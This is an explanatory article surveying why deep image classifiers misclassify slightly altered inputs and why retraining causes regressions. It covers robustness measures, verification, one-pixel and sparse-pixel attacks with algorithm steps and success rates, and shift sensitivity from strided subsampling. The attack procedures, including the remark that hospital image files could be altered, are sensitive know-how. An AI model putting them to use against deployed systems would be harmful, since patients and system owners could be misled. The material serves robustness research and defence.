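# Why tiny input changes fool deep networks, and why retraining them can break what worked before

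## Classifiers, small changes and model updates: the basic ideas

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The best ones are deep neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of simple arithmetic, with constants that come from training on labelled examples. These networks are accurate on average, but a change that a person would barely notice may lead a network to output a different label. And when engineers retrain a network to improve it, it may fail on pictures that it used to get right.

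In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, whether a photograph showed two monarch butterflies. The model's answer changed from "yes" to "no" when they moved the photograph two pixels to the left. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two networks of the same design, ResNet-152, whose training differed only in the random numbers it started from. Each network labelled 78.3% of a standard set of photographs correctly, but the two gave different labels to 10.4% of the photographs.

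### Images, scores and weights

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), has 150,528. An image is therefore a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and changing the image means moving to another point.

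From this list the network computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Farhadi and Pratt (2025), in *Lecture 3* of a University of Washington course, work through the simplest case, a picture with four pixels of brightness 56, 231, 24 and 2. The "dog" score multiplies these values by 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, adds the products and then adds a constant, 3.2, for a total of 437.9. The "cat" score, which uses different multipliers, is −96.8. Brightening the last pixel from 2 to 255 doesn't change the dog score, because its multiplier for that pixel is 0. The cat multiplier is 2.0, so the cat score rises by 506 to 409.2, and changing this one pixel reduces the gap between the scores from 534.7 to 28.7.

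A deep network stacks many such layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Between layers there is a simple non-linear step, usually replacing negative numbers with zero. The network's weights are the multipliers and constants of all its layers.

Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the scores are bad. The lecture's example computes max(0, wrong score − correct score + 1) for every wrong label and adds up the results, so the loss is zero only if the correct label leads all others by at least one point. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "car" and −1.7 for "frog". Its loss is 2.9. A picture of a car that scores 4.9 for "car", 2.0 for "frog" and 1.3 for "cat" has a loss of 0. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the average loss over the training pictures. It then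 moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of pictures, which is called stochastic gradient descent. Deep networks usually train on a different loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With either loss, a step that lowers the average can still raise the loss on a particular picture.

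### Margin and decision boundary

The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, so a negative margin means the classifier chose the wrong label. For the car above, the margin is 4.9 − 2.0 = 2.9, and for the cat it is 3.2 − 5.1 = −1.9.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring labels tie. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines it separately for each pair of labels i and j, as the inputs x where their scores are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x). The network outputs different labels on either side of the boundary, so any change that turns a right answer into a wrong one must move the image across it.

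A large margin does not necessarily mean a large distance from the boundary, because the margin is a difference between scores and its scale is arbitrary. When Farhadi and Pratt double all the weights of their linear classifier, every score doubles and the car's margin goes from 2.9 to 5.8, but the boundary does not move because the ties fall in the same places. Answers can also flip where the network was not already undecided. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that in the butterfly case, small shifts caused large swings in the probability of "yes", which had not been close to one half.

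### Measuring a change

Whether a change counts as small depends on the yardstick. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ. In a colour image a pixel counts once, whether one of its three values has changed or all of them.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.
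- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images: square the change to each value, add the squares, and take the square root.

The table applies them to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1.

| Change | L0 | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel turned from black to white | 1 | 1.0 | 1.73 |
| Every value moved by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file allows | 50,176 | 0.004 | 1.52 |

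The single white pixel is the smallest possible change in L0 and the largest possible in L-infinity. The faint change to the whole image is large in L0 but small in L-infinity, and the two changes are similar in size in L2. Carlini and Wagner used a faint change of this kind to make an ImageNet network misclassify images, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no one can see.

What a claim of robustness covers depends on how the size of a change is measured. A common limit in this research is 8/255 in L-infinity. Turning a black pixel white is a change about 32 times that limit, so a network that withstands every change within the limit may still fail when one pixel changes. L0, L-infinity and L2 are all poor measures of shifts. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel gives almost every position its neighbour's value, and the difference is large wherever the picture has a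 sharp edge. The shifted copy can therefore be far from the original by all three measures and still look the same to a person.

### Searched changes and random ones

How a change is produced matters as much as its size. A worst-case change is found by searching for one that fools a particular network. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues defined the search as finding, for an image x, the change r with the smallest L2 norm such that the network gives x + r a chosen wrong label and x + r is still a valid image. They solved this approximately with gradients, much as in training, but adjusted the pixels and kept the weights fixed. They called the resulting images adversarial examples.

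Random changes do far less harm than searched changes of the same size. On handwritten digits, searched changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy down to 0%. Random noise averaging 1, the full range from black to white, left the digits hardly readable but accuracy at 51%. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found the same gap on full-size photographs. For ResNet50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, a search found a damaging change for 94.2% of ImageNet images. They then tested each of those images with 2,000 random changes, up to ten times the size of the searched one. The network misclassified only 2.5% of the images under any of these random changes.

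Adding noise and watching for errors is thus a poor way to look for adversarial examples, but it can help measure average-case performance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines this as the expected accuracy over a family of changes chosen without regard to the network, and distinguishes it from worst-case performance, the lowest accuracy that any change within a small size limit can cause. A designer worried about attackers needs to know the worst case, but the average may be enough if the concern is a dusty lens. The two-pixel shift of the butterflies is more like the dusty lens, since a slight movement of the camera could cause something similar without any attacker.

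### Testing and verification

Testing means running the network on chosen inputs and counting the errors. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, point out that this count is only a lower bound. An engineer who finds n failing inputs knows that at least n exist, but security requires assurance that at most n exist. An attack that searches for failing inputs is a more demanding test, but it is still a test, and its result depends on how good the search is. For example, defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried.

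Verification relies on a proof rather than a sample of inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the task as showing that a property of the network's output holds for all inputs x in a set X. In practice, the software looks for a counterexample, and the property is proved if it shows that none exists. It may also run out of time and return no verdict. For a classifier, X is typically every image within some distance of one test image, and the property is that the correct label's score exceeds every other label's score, meaning the margin is positive throughout X.

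If an attacker may change any one pixel of a 32 by 32 image to any colour, there are about 17 billion possible images, and a fast computer could test them one by one. If the attacker may instead change every value by up to 8/255, the number of possible images has about 3,780 digits. Testing them all is impossible, so proving that none of them fools the classifier requires an argument that covers the whole set at once.

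Goodfellow and Papernot note that the guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of particular images, and nobody can list in advance all the images that a system will meet. It also covers only one particular network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines the network under verification as a function whose parameters are constants. Changing the weights therefore produces a different function, which the existing proof does not cover.

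### Retraining and regression

Engineers update deployed systems by retraining them, which means producing new weights. They can start again from random weights, or they can fine-tune the old ones, which means continuing to train them, usually on new data.

A regression is a case or a property that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The word comes from software engineering and has nothing to do with regression in statistics, the prediction of a number. Yan and colleagues call a regression on a single test input a negative flip, and the opposite event, an old mistake that the new version corrects, a positive flip. The two are tied to accuracy by simple bookkeeping:

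new accuracy − old accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate,

where each rate is a share of all test inputs. Accuracy records only the difference between the flips, so it can stay level or rise while negative flips pile up. Take the two ResNet-152 networks as an old and a new version, and suppose, as Yan and colleagues do, that their disagreements split evenly. In every 1,000 photographs, the update then corrects 52 and spoils another 52. The old version had 783 right and so does the new one.

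An update can break things silently, in the sense that the overall score doesn't show the loss. Anyone who has kept the old version's answers can still find the negative flips by comparing old and new answers image by image. A lost robustness property is harder to notice, because the new network may label every test image correctly and still give a wrong answer somewhere near one of them, where the old network provably gave none. Finding that error takes another round of verification or an attack that happens to hit it.

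### History

Work on deceiving classifiers is older than deep networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to an email could get spam past simple filters. Szegedy and colleagues first reported adversarial examples in deep networks in December 2013. Surprisingly, many of their altered images also fooled networks trained separately on different data. Biggio, Corona and colleagues independently developed a similar gradient-based search that year, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (online edition 2017). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the weakness on the largely linear behaviour of networks and used adversarial examples as training data. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) reported that changing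 one randomly chosen pixel, with a few tries, was often enough to fool a network on low-resolution images. Yan and colleagues formalised the problem of negative flips in 2020. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a history of published defences against adversarial examples that stronger attacks later broke, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call even robustness to small, bounded changes "largely unsolved to this day".

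## Changing the values of one or a few pixels

A few-pixel attack searches for a way to make the network give a wrong answer by changing at most k pixels of an image, each to any colour. The rest stays the same, so a person can still easily recognise the image, even when the changed pixels stand out.

### The search problem

Take an image x that a network correctly labels y, and write f_j(x) for the network's score for label j. The attacker picks at most k pixels and a new colour for each, which gives a new image x′. The attack succeeds if the margin becomes negative:

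m(x′) = f_y(x′) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x′) < 0.

This is an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong label.

A computer can try every one-pixel change to a 32 by 32 image, but there are 9.3 trillion ways to choose five pixels, and about 10^49 possible images when their colours can vary too. For 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, the number of ways to choose the positions has 171 digits. The pixels are also hard to choose separately, because one that has little effect by itself may matter in combination with others.

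Gradients help less here than with other kinds of attack. Under an L-infinity or L2 limit, the standard method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the margin and returns to the nearest allowed image if the step went too far. This method relies on every point between two allowed images also being allowed, which isn't true when the limit is on the number of changed pixels. If k = 1, for example, a dark image can have one pixel turned white in the top left corner or one in the bottom right, but the image halfway between these two has two changed pixels, so it breaks the limit. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) observe in *Sparse-RS* that projected gradient descent measures robustness accurately in L-infinity and L2 but not in L0, for this reason.

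### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) studied the extreme case, k = 1, in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. Their attack is black-box, meaning that it uses only the network's outputs (here the probability of each label), not its weights or gradients. It searches using differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations.

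Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the column and row of one pixel, and its new red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 candidates at random positions and in random colours. In every generation it makes 400 new candidates, or children, each from three randomly chosen members of the population:

child = a + 0.5 × (b − c).

The rule applies to each of the five numbers separately. If a, b and c lie in columns 10, 20 and 14, the child lies in column 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13. The program then compares each child with one existing candidate, its parent. It applies each candidate's change separately to the original image and runs the network on both results. It keeps the candidate that gives the higher probability for the target label in a targeted attack, or the lower probability for the correct label in the untargeted attack on ImageNet. The search ends after 100 generations,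 or sooner if the probability passes a set threshold.

The minus sign in the rule makes the search adjust its step size. While the candidates are scattered, the differences between them are large and the children land far away. As the candidates gather around a promising pixel, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. An earlier version of the paper by Su and colleagues has a plus sign, which must be a misprint, because the average first-generation child on a 32-pixel-wide image would then land in column 33, outside the picture. The latest version has the minus sign. Some of its results also differ slightly, and the table gives the latest ones. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. All the networks are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the picture.

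| Test images | Network | Images broken by one pixel | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | Network in Network | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | VGG16 | 63.5% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10, original | All-convolutional network | 22.6% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10, original | Network in Network | 35.2% | 60.1% |
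| CIFAR-10, original | VGG16 | 31.4% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 16.0% | 22.9% |

The best-known result from this work is that changing one pixel can fool a network on about 68% of images. That figure is the average of the first three rows, which come from a test set on the competition website Kaggle that includes images altered by rotation, clipping, blurring or added bad pixels. Su and colleagues also attacked images in this set that the network already misclassified, treating its prediction as the true label. On the original CIFAR-10 they attacked only correctly classified images, and the success rate fell by half or more. They suggest that the attack was harder there because the networks were more accurate and more confident on the cleaner images. A success rate of a quarter to a third is therefore the better estimate for ordinary photographs of this size.

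The confidence figures are not directly comparable. On the Kaggle images, the search continued until the target label's probability passed 90% or the generations ran out. On the original images, it stopped as soon as the wrong label became more probable than the correct one, so lower confidence was expected.

The ImageNet result comes from only 105 images and from AlexNet, a 2012 network that classified just 57% of the test images correctly before any attack. The network's confidence in its wrong answers was low because the search only reduced the probability of the correct label, without raising that of any particular wrong one. However, Su and colleagues used the same number of candidates as for CIFAR-10, although a 227 by 227 image has about 50 times as many pixel positions, so a longer search might have fooled the network on more images.

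The attack changed the pixels' colours substantially, shifting their red, green and blue values by an average of 123 to 158 on a scale that ends at 255. The search also took many runs of the network, 12,400 to 25,600 on average. Some images needed little searching, however, since changing random pixels to random colours fooled the all-convolutional network on 49.7% of the Kaggle images, Network in Network on 41.7% and VGG16 on 15.6%. It is hard to tell from this how much differential evolution adds, because Su and colleagues describe the random search as 100 tries per image but also state that both methods used 80,000 evaluations.

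Some confusions were much easier to cause than others. Changing one pixel often caused a cat to be classified as a dog, but hardly ever as a car. Usually a pair of classes was about equally easy to confuse in both directions, though ships were mistaken for aeroplanes far more often than the reverse. In one rare case, a photograph of a dog could be misclassified as any of the nine other classes by changing a different single pixel for each. Allowing changes to three pixels instead of one raised the success rate on the all-convolutional network from 68.7% to 86.5% of the Kaggle images.

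### Stronger searches

Later attacks usually allow more pixels and search much more efficiently. Sparse-RS, by Croce and colleagues, is a black-box attack built on random search. It starts with k random pixels and gives each a random colour whose red, green and blue values are each either 0 or the maximum, which leaves eight possible colours instead of 16.7 million. At each step it swaps some of the pixels for others chosen at random, with new random colours, and runs the network on the result. It keeps the swap if the margin has fallen, and otherwise discards it and tries another. It replaces a large share of the pixels in early steps and only a few in later ones.

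Sparse-RS is a simple search, but it beat white-box attacks, which can use the network's weights and gradients. Croce and colleagues let each attack change 50 pixels of an ImageNet photograph and measured robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the attack. A ResNet-50's robust accuracy was 18.8% under a white-box version of projected gradient descent and 4.2% under Sparse-RS. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS broke every image that a VGG network had classified correctly, and half of them took no more than 25 runs of the network.

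Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, made gradient search work better under a pixel limit. Their attack gives every pixel a number and changes the k pixels with the highest numbers. Because these numbers can vary smoothly, the attack can adjust them with gradient steps, which it alternates with steps that adjust the colours. If it stops making progress, it draws a new set of pixels. To make evaluation more reliable, Zhong and Liu combine Sparse-PGD with a black-box attack, Sparse-RS, in a standard test called sparse-AutoAttack. The test runs two variants of Sparse-PGD along with Sparse-RS, and counts an image as broken if any of the three attacks fools the network.

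*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) explains why one attack was not enough. Sparse-PGD moves to each new set of pixels whether or not the margin has fallen, so it does badly where the gradient is misleading. Against networks trained on its own attacks, it left 75 to 84% of images unbroken, while Sparse-RS left 35 to 61%. Sparse-RS checks every move but picks pixels without using the gradient, so it wastes steps where the gradient could have helped.

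The paper's own attack, gradient-guided random search, lets the gradient suggest a swap and the network's actual output decide whether to keep it:

1. Change k random pixels to random colours, run the network, and calculate the margin and its gradient.
2. For every unchanged pixel, use the gradient to predict how far the margin would fall if the pixel took its best new colour. For every changed pixel, predict how much its present colour is contributing.
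3. Draw some unchanged pixels to add, with a mild preference for high predictions, and an equal number of changed pixels to drop, with a stronger preference for those that seem to contribute least.
4. Set each new pixel's red, green and blue values to 0 or 1, whichever should lower the margin according to the sign of the gradient.
5. Run the network on the result and keep the swap only if the margin is lower. If it isn't, try other pixels, and do not propose the rejected ones again until a swap succeeds.

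Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the margin's gradient for these values is −2, 1 and 0.5. Raising red to 1 should lower the margin by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Reducing green and blue to 0 should lower it by 0.5 and 0.45. Changing the pixel to pure red should therefore lower the margin the most, by 2.55.

Such predictions are often wrong, because changing a whole pixel is too large a change for a gradient to predict its effect reliably. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was −0.17 for adding a pixel, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.43 for dropping one. The attack therefore follows the predictions loosely when adding pixels and more closely when dropping them. It draws pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the prediction in standard deviations from the average and T is 4 for adding and 1 for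 dropping. A pixel with a prediction two standard deviations above the average is then 1.6 times as likely as an average one to be chosen next for adding, and 7.4 times as likely for dropping.

Checking each swap matters more than any other part of the attack's design. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows this with a simple model in which 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful, and an attack that changes 20 pixels succeeds once 10 of them are useful ones. When the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every move succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while one that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps. The effect is smaller in real networks. When the new attack accepted every swap, the ordinary ResNet-50's robust accuracy at 50 pixels appeared to be 27.3%, instead of 3.3% with checking.

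### Robust accuracy of ordinary networks

The next table shows the robust accuracy of two ordinarily trained networks from the same paper. Each attack had 10,000 steps per image and was tested on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Network and images | Pixels changed | Share of image | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD (better variant) | Sparse-AutoAttack | Gradient-guided random search |
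|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.5% | 6.8% | 8.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20 | 0.04% | 20.0% | 23.9% | 17.6% | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

An ordinary network thus has almost no resistance once an attacker can change a handful of pixels. By changing at most three pixels per image, sparse-AutoAttack reduced the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy to 20.6%. The ImageNet network takes more pixels to break, but they make up a smaller share of the image. Fifty of its 50,176 pixels are 0.1% of the image, while five pixels are 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 image.

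Like any result from an attack, these figures are only upper bounds on true robustness. If an image counts as broken when either sparse-AutoAttack or gradient-guided random search breaks it, robust accuracy drops to 5.0% at five pixels on CIFAR-10 and to 2.0% at 50 pixels on ImageNet. Under GreedyPixel, a weaker attack that sets pixels one at a time in a fixed order, the same CIFAR-10 network appeared to have a robust accuracy of 61.1% at five pixels.

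The new attack's main advantage over sparse-AutoAttack is speed, because it needs one search per image instead of up to three. It was significantly stronger on 8 of the paper's 18 main comparisons, most of them on specially trained networks, and significantly weaker on one. It was also significantly weaker on the ordinary ResNet-50 at 100 pixels, which was not among the 18.

### Newer models and other data

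Most of the evidence comes from small images and convolutional networks. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, searched the literature from October 2017 to February 2026 and selected 32 studies. Many used only CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 handwritten digits, and the reviewers rated the diversity of data as high in just four. They judged 28 studies reproducible, but only two came with complete code. The studies also differ so much in networks, images and attack settings that one cannot rank the attacks by their success rates. The reviewers warn that relying on small datasets may exaggerate the real-world danger.

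On the original CIFAR-10 images, the one-pixel attack failed at least about two-thirds of the time, and when it worked, the average confidence was below 61%. Morshed and colleagues are less careful in their summary, where they write that changing a single pixel can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification". The word "reliably" better fits attacks that change ten or more pixels in these images.

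The 32 studies contain almost nothing on vision transformers, a newer type of network that cuts the picture into square patches and relates them to one another. Studies of attacks that change more pixels do cover them, but the results conflict. In *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021), an attack on 256 pixels of an ImageNet picture left a transformer with a robust accuracy of 6.0%, compared with 14.0% for ResNet-50 and 23.6% for ResNet-101. A third convolutional network, a Wide ResNet, kept only 1.3%, so convolutional networks were not consistently more robust than the transformer. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that plain transformers resisted few-pixel attacks better than hybrids that include convolutional layers.

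Neither result is strong evidence, because both attacks were probably too weak. The first left ResNet-50 with 14.0% accuracy after changing 256 pixels, whereas the 2026 attack left a network of the same design with 0.9% after changing 100. The second used an older method, JSMA, which changes the pixels with the largest predicted effect, and generated only 100 adversarial images. When Croce and colleagues tried an adapted version of JSMA on ResNet-50, the network kept a robust accuracy of 60.4% at 50 pixels, compared with 4.2% under Sparse-RS. The best recent attacks have been tested on one transformer, XCiT, which was trained to resist faint changes to the whole image. It kept 26.4% accuracy at 50 pixels, while convolutional networks with similar training kept 4 to 8%. It is still unclear how a transformer without such training would do under these attacks.

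Some multimodal models, which handle both text and images, can classify a picture by scoring how well it matches a written description of each label, without any training on that particular list of labels. In *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) attacked four such models (ALIGN, AltCLIP, CLIP and GroupViT) and two ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They used differential evolution to change 4, 9 or 16 pixels, either scattered over the image or joined in a line or a square. Scattered pixels were the most effective against five of the six models. The exception was ALIGN, which processes images with a convolutional network. Altering a square of 4 by 4 pixels, 0.02% of the picture, changed its answer in 99% of attempts.

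Overall, the multimodal models were easier to fool than the two classifiers. Botocan and colleagues suspect this is related to how the multimodal models were trained. Those models were also much less accurate before the attack, at 32 to 70% on ImageNet compared with about 80% for the classifiers. A model that is often wrong is likely to have small margins on many of the images it gets right, which could explain part of the difference. All of these models are several years old and much weaker than the multimodal systems of 2026.

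### From image files to cameras and clinics

All the attacks above require the attacker to edit the image after the camera has recorded it. The attacker must also either run the network many times and read its scores, or have a copy of its weights. Limiting the number of tries is only a partial defence, because Sparse-RS sometimes needs very few. Returning only the final label would block these attacks, though other methods work without the scores.

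The attacks usually change the image at the size the network receives, which is often much smaller than the original. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has about 240 pixels for every one in a 224 by 224 input. If the software averages neighbouring pixels when it shrinks the picture, recolouring one original pixel has almost no effect, and the attacker would have to recolour a whole block. Botocan and colleagues changed the images after resizing so that differences in resizing would not affect their comparison of models, but an attacker who can only upload a photograph can't do that.

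Attacking through a camera is even harder, because scattered dots on a real object would have to line up with particular pixels while the distance, angle and light keep changing. Morshed and colleagues describe one physical test on traffic signs, in which the attack succeeded 25% of the time at viewing angles of up to 45 degrees. A connected patch, such as a sticker, is more practical. Croce and colleagues report very high success rates for patches of 20 by 20 pixels, 0.8% of an ImageNet picture, but they tested these on image files, not physical objects. Researchers have also mostly used patches against object detectors, the networks that find and mark each object in a scene. All the detector studies that Botocan and colleagues cite, some of them on aerial photographs, concern patches, so success rates for scattered pixels on classifiers are weak evidence about detectors.

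A dead or stuck pixel in a camera is an accidental one-pixel change, but its position and colour are not chosen to fool the network. Su and colleagues' random changes give a rough idea of the risk. They caused 16 to 50% of the Kaggle images to be misclassified, but an image counted if any one of at least 100 tries succeeded. A stuck pixel is equivalent to a single try, always in the same place, so on average it should do much less harm. With a high-resolution sensor, resizing the image would usually weaken the pixel's effect further.

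Medical images are a more realistic target, because they are stored and sent as files that someone with access to a hospital's network could alter. Morshed and colleagues describe an attack on a model that looks for dividing cells in 64-by-64-pixel images of breast tissue, a sign of how fast a tumour is growing. Changing one pixel fooled the model in 91% of cases in which it had found a dividing cell, and lowered its confidence from 0.96 to 0.10. It was harder to make the model find a dividing cell where there was none. The changed pixels were often yellow, white or black, which could stand out in a stained tissue sample if anyone looked closely. In another study in the review, on small medical images of several kinds, one-pixel changes worked less well on greyscale pictures than on colour ones.

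## Shifting an image by one or two pixels

Shifting an image by a pixel or two requires no search, unlike an attack that changes a few pixels. Convolutional networks should also handle shifts better than other changes, since a main reason for inventing them was to tolerate movement.

### Convolution and stride

A convolutional layer measures how well its filter matches the picture at each position, producing a grid of numbers called a feature map. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the whole map moves with it. Many networks end with global pooling, which adds up or averages each map over all positions, so the result doesn't depend on where the matches are. A network built only from these steps would give a picture and its shifted copy the same scores, apart from effects at the edges. Kunihiko Fukushima used this reasoning in the 1980s for the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's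 convolutional networks.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) explain that the reasoning fails because networks save computation by subsampling, which discards most positions between the picture and the answer. A layer with a stride of 2, for example, keeps only every second position in each direction.

In a row of positions numbered from 0, a detector outputs 1 where it finds its pattern and 0 elsewhere. The pattern is at position 4, and the layer keeps only the even-numbered positions. A one-pixel shift moves the pattern to position 5, which the layer discards. The table also shows what happens if the network first blurs the map by replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour.

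| | Position 3 | Position 4 (kept) | Position 5 | Position 6 (kept) | Sum of kept values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shifted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, blurred | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shifted, blurred | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Without the blur, the detector finds the pattern both times, but its second response never reaches the next layer. Blurring makes the sum the same in both cases.

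The strides of a network's layers multiply. In InceptionResNetV2, a large convolutional network, their product is 60, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance only when an image shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is one shift in 3,600. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports this pattern in measured accuracy, which peaks when the shift matches the stride of the pooling layers and dips in between, even in networks that end with global pooling.

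### When subsampling does no harm

Under the Shannon-Nyquist sampling theorem, the kept values determine the discarded ones if the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in the map. For a stride of s, no ripple in the map may repeat more often than once every 2s positions, or every four positions for a stride of 2. A faster ripple causes aliasing, in which a fine pattern turns into a false coarse one. For example, the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 repeat every two positions, so keeping every second value gives either all ones or all zeros, depending on where the pattern starts, and both look like a flat map.

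Azulay and Weiss prove that global pooling is safe when the condition holds. Write r(x) for the value at position x and x_i for the kept positions. The theorem allows one to fill in every value from the kept ones with a fixed curve B:

r(x) = Σ_i B(x − x_i) r(x_i).

Adding this up over all positions gives

Σ_x r(x) = Σ_i r(x_i) Σ_x B(x − x_i) = K Σ_i r(x_i),

where K is the total of the curve's values and is the same for every kept position. The sum on the left covers the whole map, so a shift doesn't change it. The sum over the kept positions therefore can't change either. With a stride of 2, K is 2, which agrees with the blurred example: the whole map adds up to 1 and the kept values to 1/2.

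The three-weight blur in the example does not fully meet the theorem's condition. It weakens fast ripples but removes only the fastest one, which alternates at every position. Removing that ripple is enough for this sum.

Blurring before subsampling would not be enough in a real network, because a non-linear step usually follows and can create new fast ripples. Azulay and Weiss show this using a wider blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. After blurring and subsampling, a single spike becomes 0, 4, 4, 0, and its shifted copy becomes 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8. If the next step subtracts 5 from each value and replaces negative results with zero, the first sum becomes 0 and the second becomes 1. (Azulay and Weiss give 6 for the second, which would be right if the step kept values above 5 unchanged. The sums differ either way.) Blurring alone therefore can't guarantee that a real network keeps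 its totals steady, because that also depends on the weights it learned.

They also trained small classifiers on the output of intermediate layers to see how the shift affected each stage of the network. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the labels when the classifier used early layers. The share grew with depth, as expected if each round of subsampling and non-linear steps adds to the problem.

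### How often one pixel changes the label

To measure the effect, Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and six trained networks, three from each of two popular software packages, Keras and PyTorch. They made pairs of nearly identical images in four ways:

- Crop: cut a random square out of the photograph, as in training, and resize it to the network's input size. For the second image, move the square diagonally by one pixel.
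- Black background: shrink the photograph so that its shorter side is 100 pixels, and place it at random on a black 224 by 224 image. For the second image, place it one pixel further along.
- Filled background: do the same, but fill the background with colours blended from the photograph.
- Resizing: keep the small photograph in place on the black background, but enlarge it by one pixel.

The table gives the share of images whose top label changed, for two of the four tests and the five networks with exact figures.

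| Network | Package | Crop | Black background |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

The best-known figure from this work, that the prediction changed for up to 30% of images, comes from the harsher tests, in which the pictures look unlike anything in the training set. With ordinary crops, the range was 5 to 14%, which is still high for a fixed shift that nobody chose to fool the network. The two versions of ResNet50 have the same basic design, yet one was more than twice as unstable on crops as the other, so training must matter as well as stride.

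Some label changes correct an earlier mistake. Not all the changes were between two labels that were almost tied. The probability of the original top label changed by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points with crops and 3 to 9 on the black background, including the many images whose label stayed the same.

### Why training on shifted images was not a cure

All these networks had trained on randomly placed crops, a form of data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training pictures. A picture and the same picture shifted by one pixel were therefore equally likely to appear in training. The networks could have learned smooth filters that meet the sampling condition, but the training loss falls just as much if they become insensitive to shifts only in the training pictures.

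Those pictures are less varied than they seem. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the photographs were centred close-ups of the face. A network can learn to tolerate shifts of these close-ups without learning anything about a small terrier in the corner of a field.

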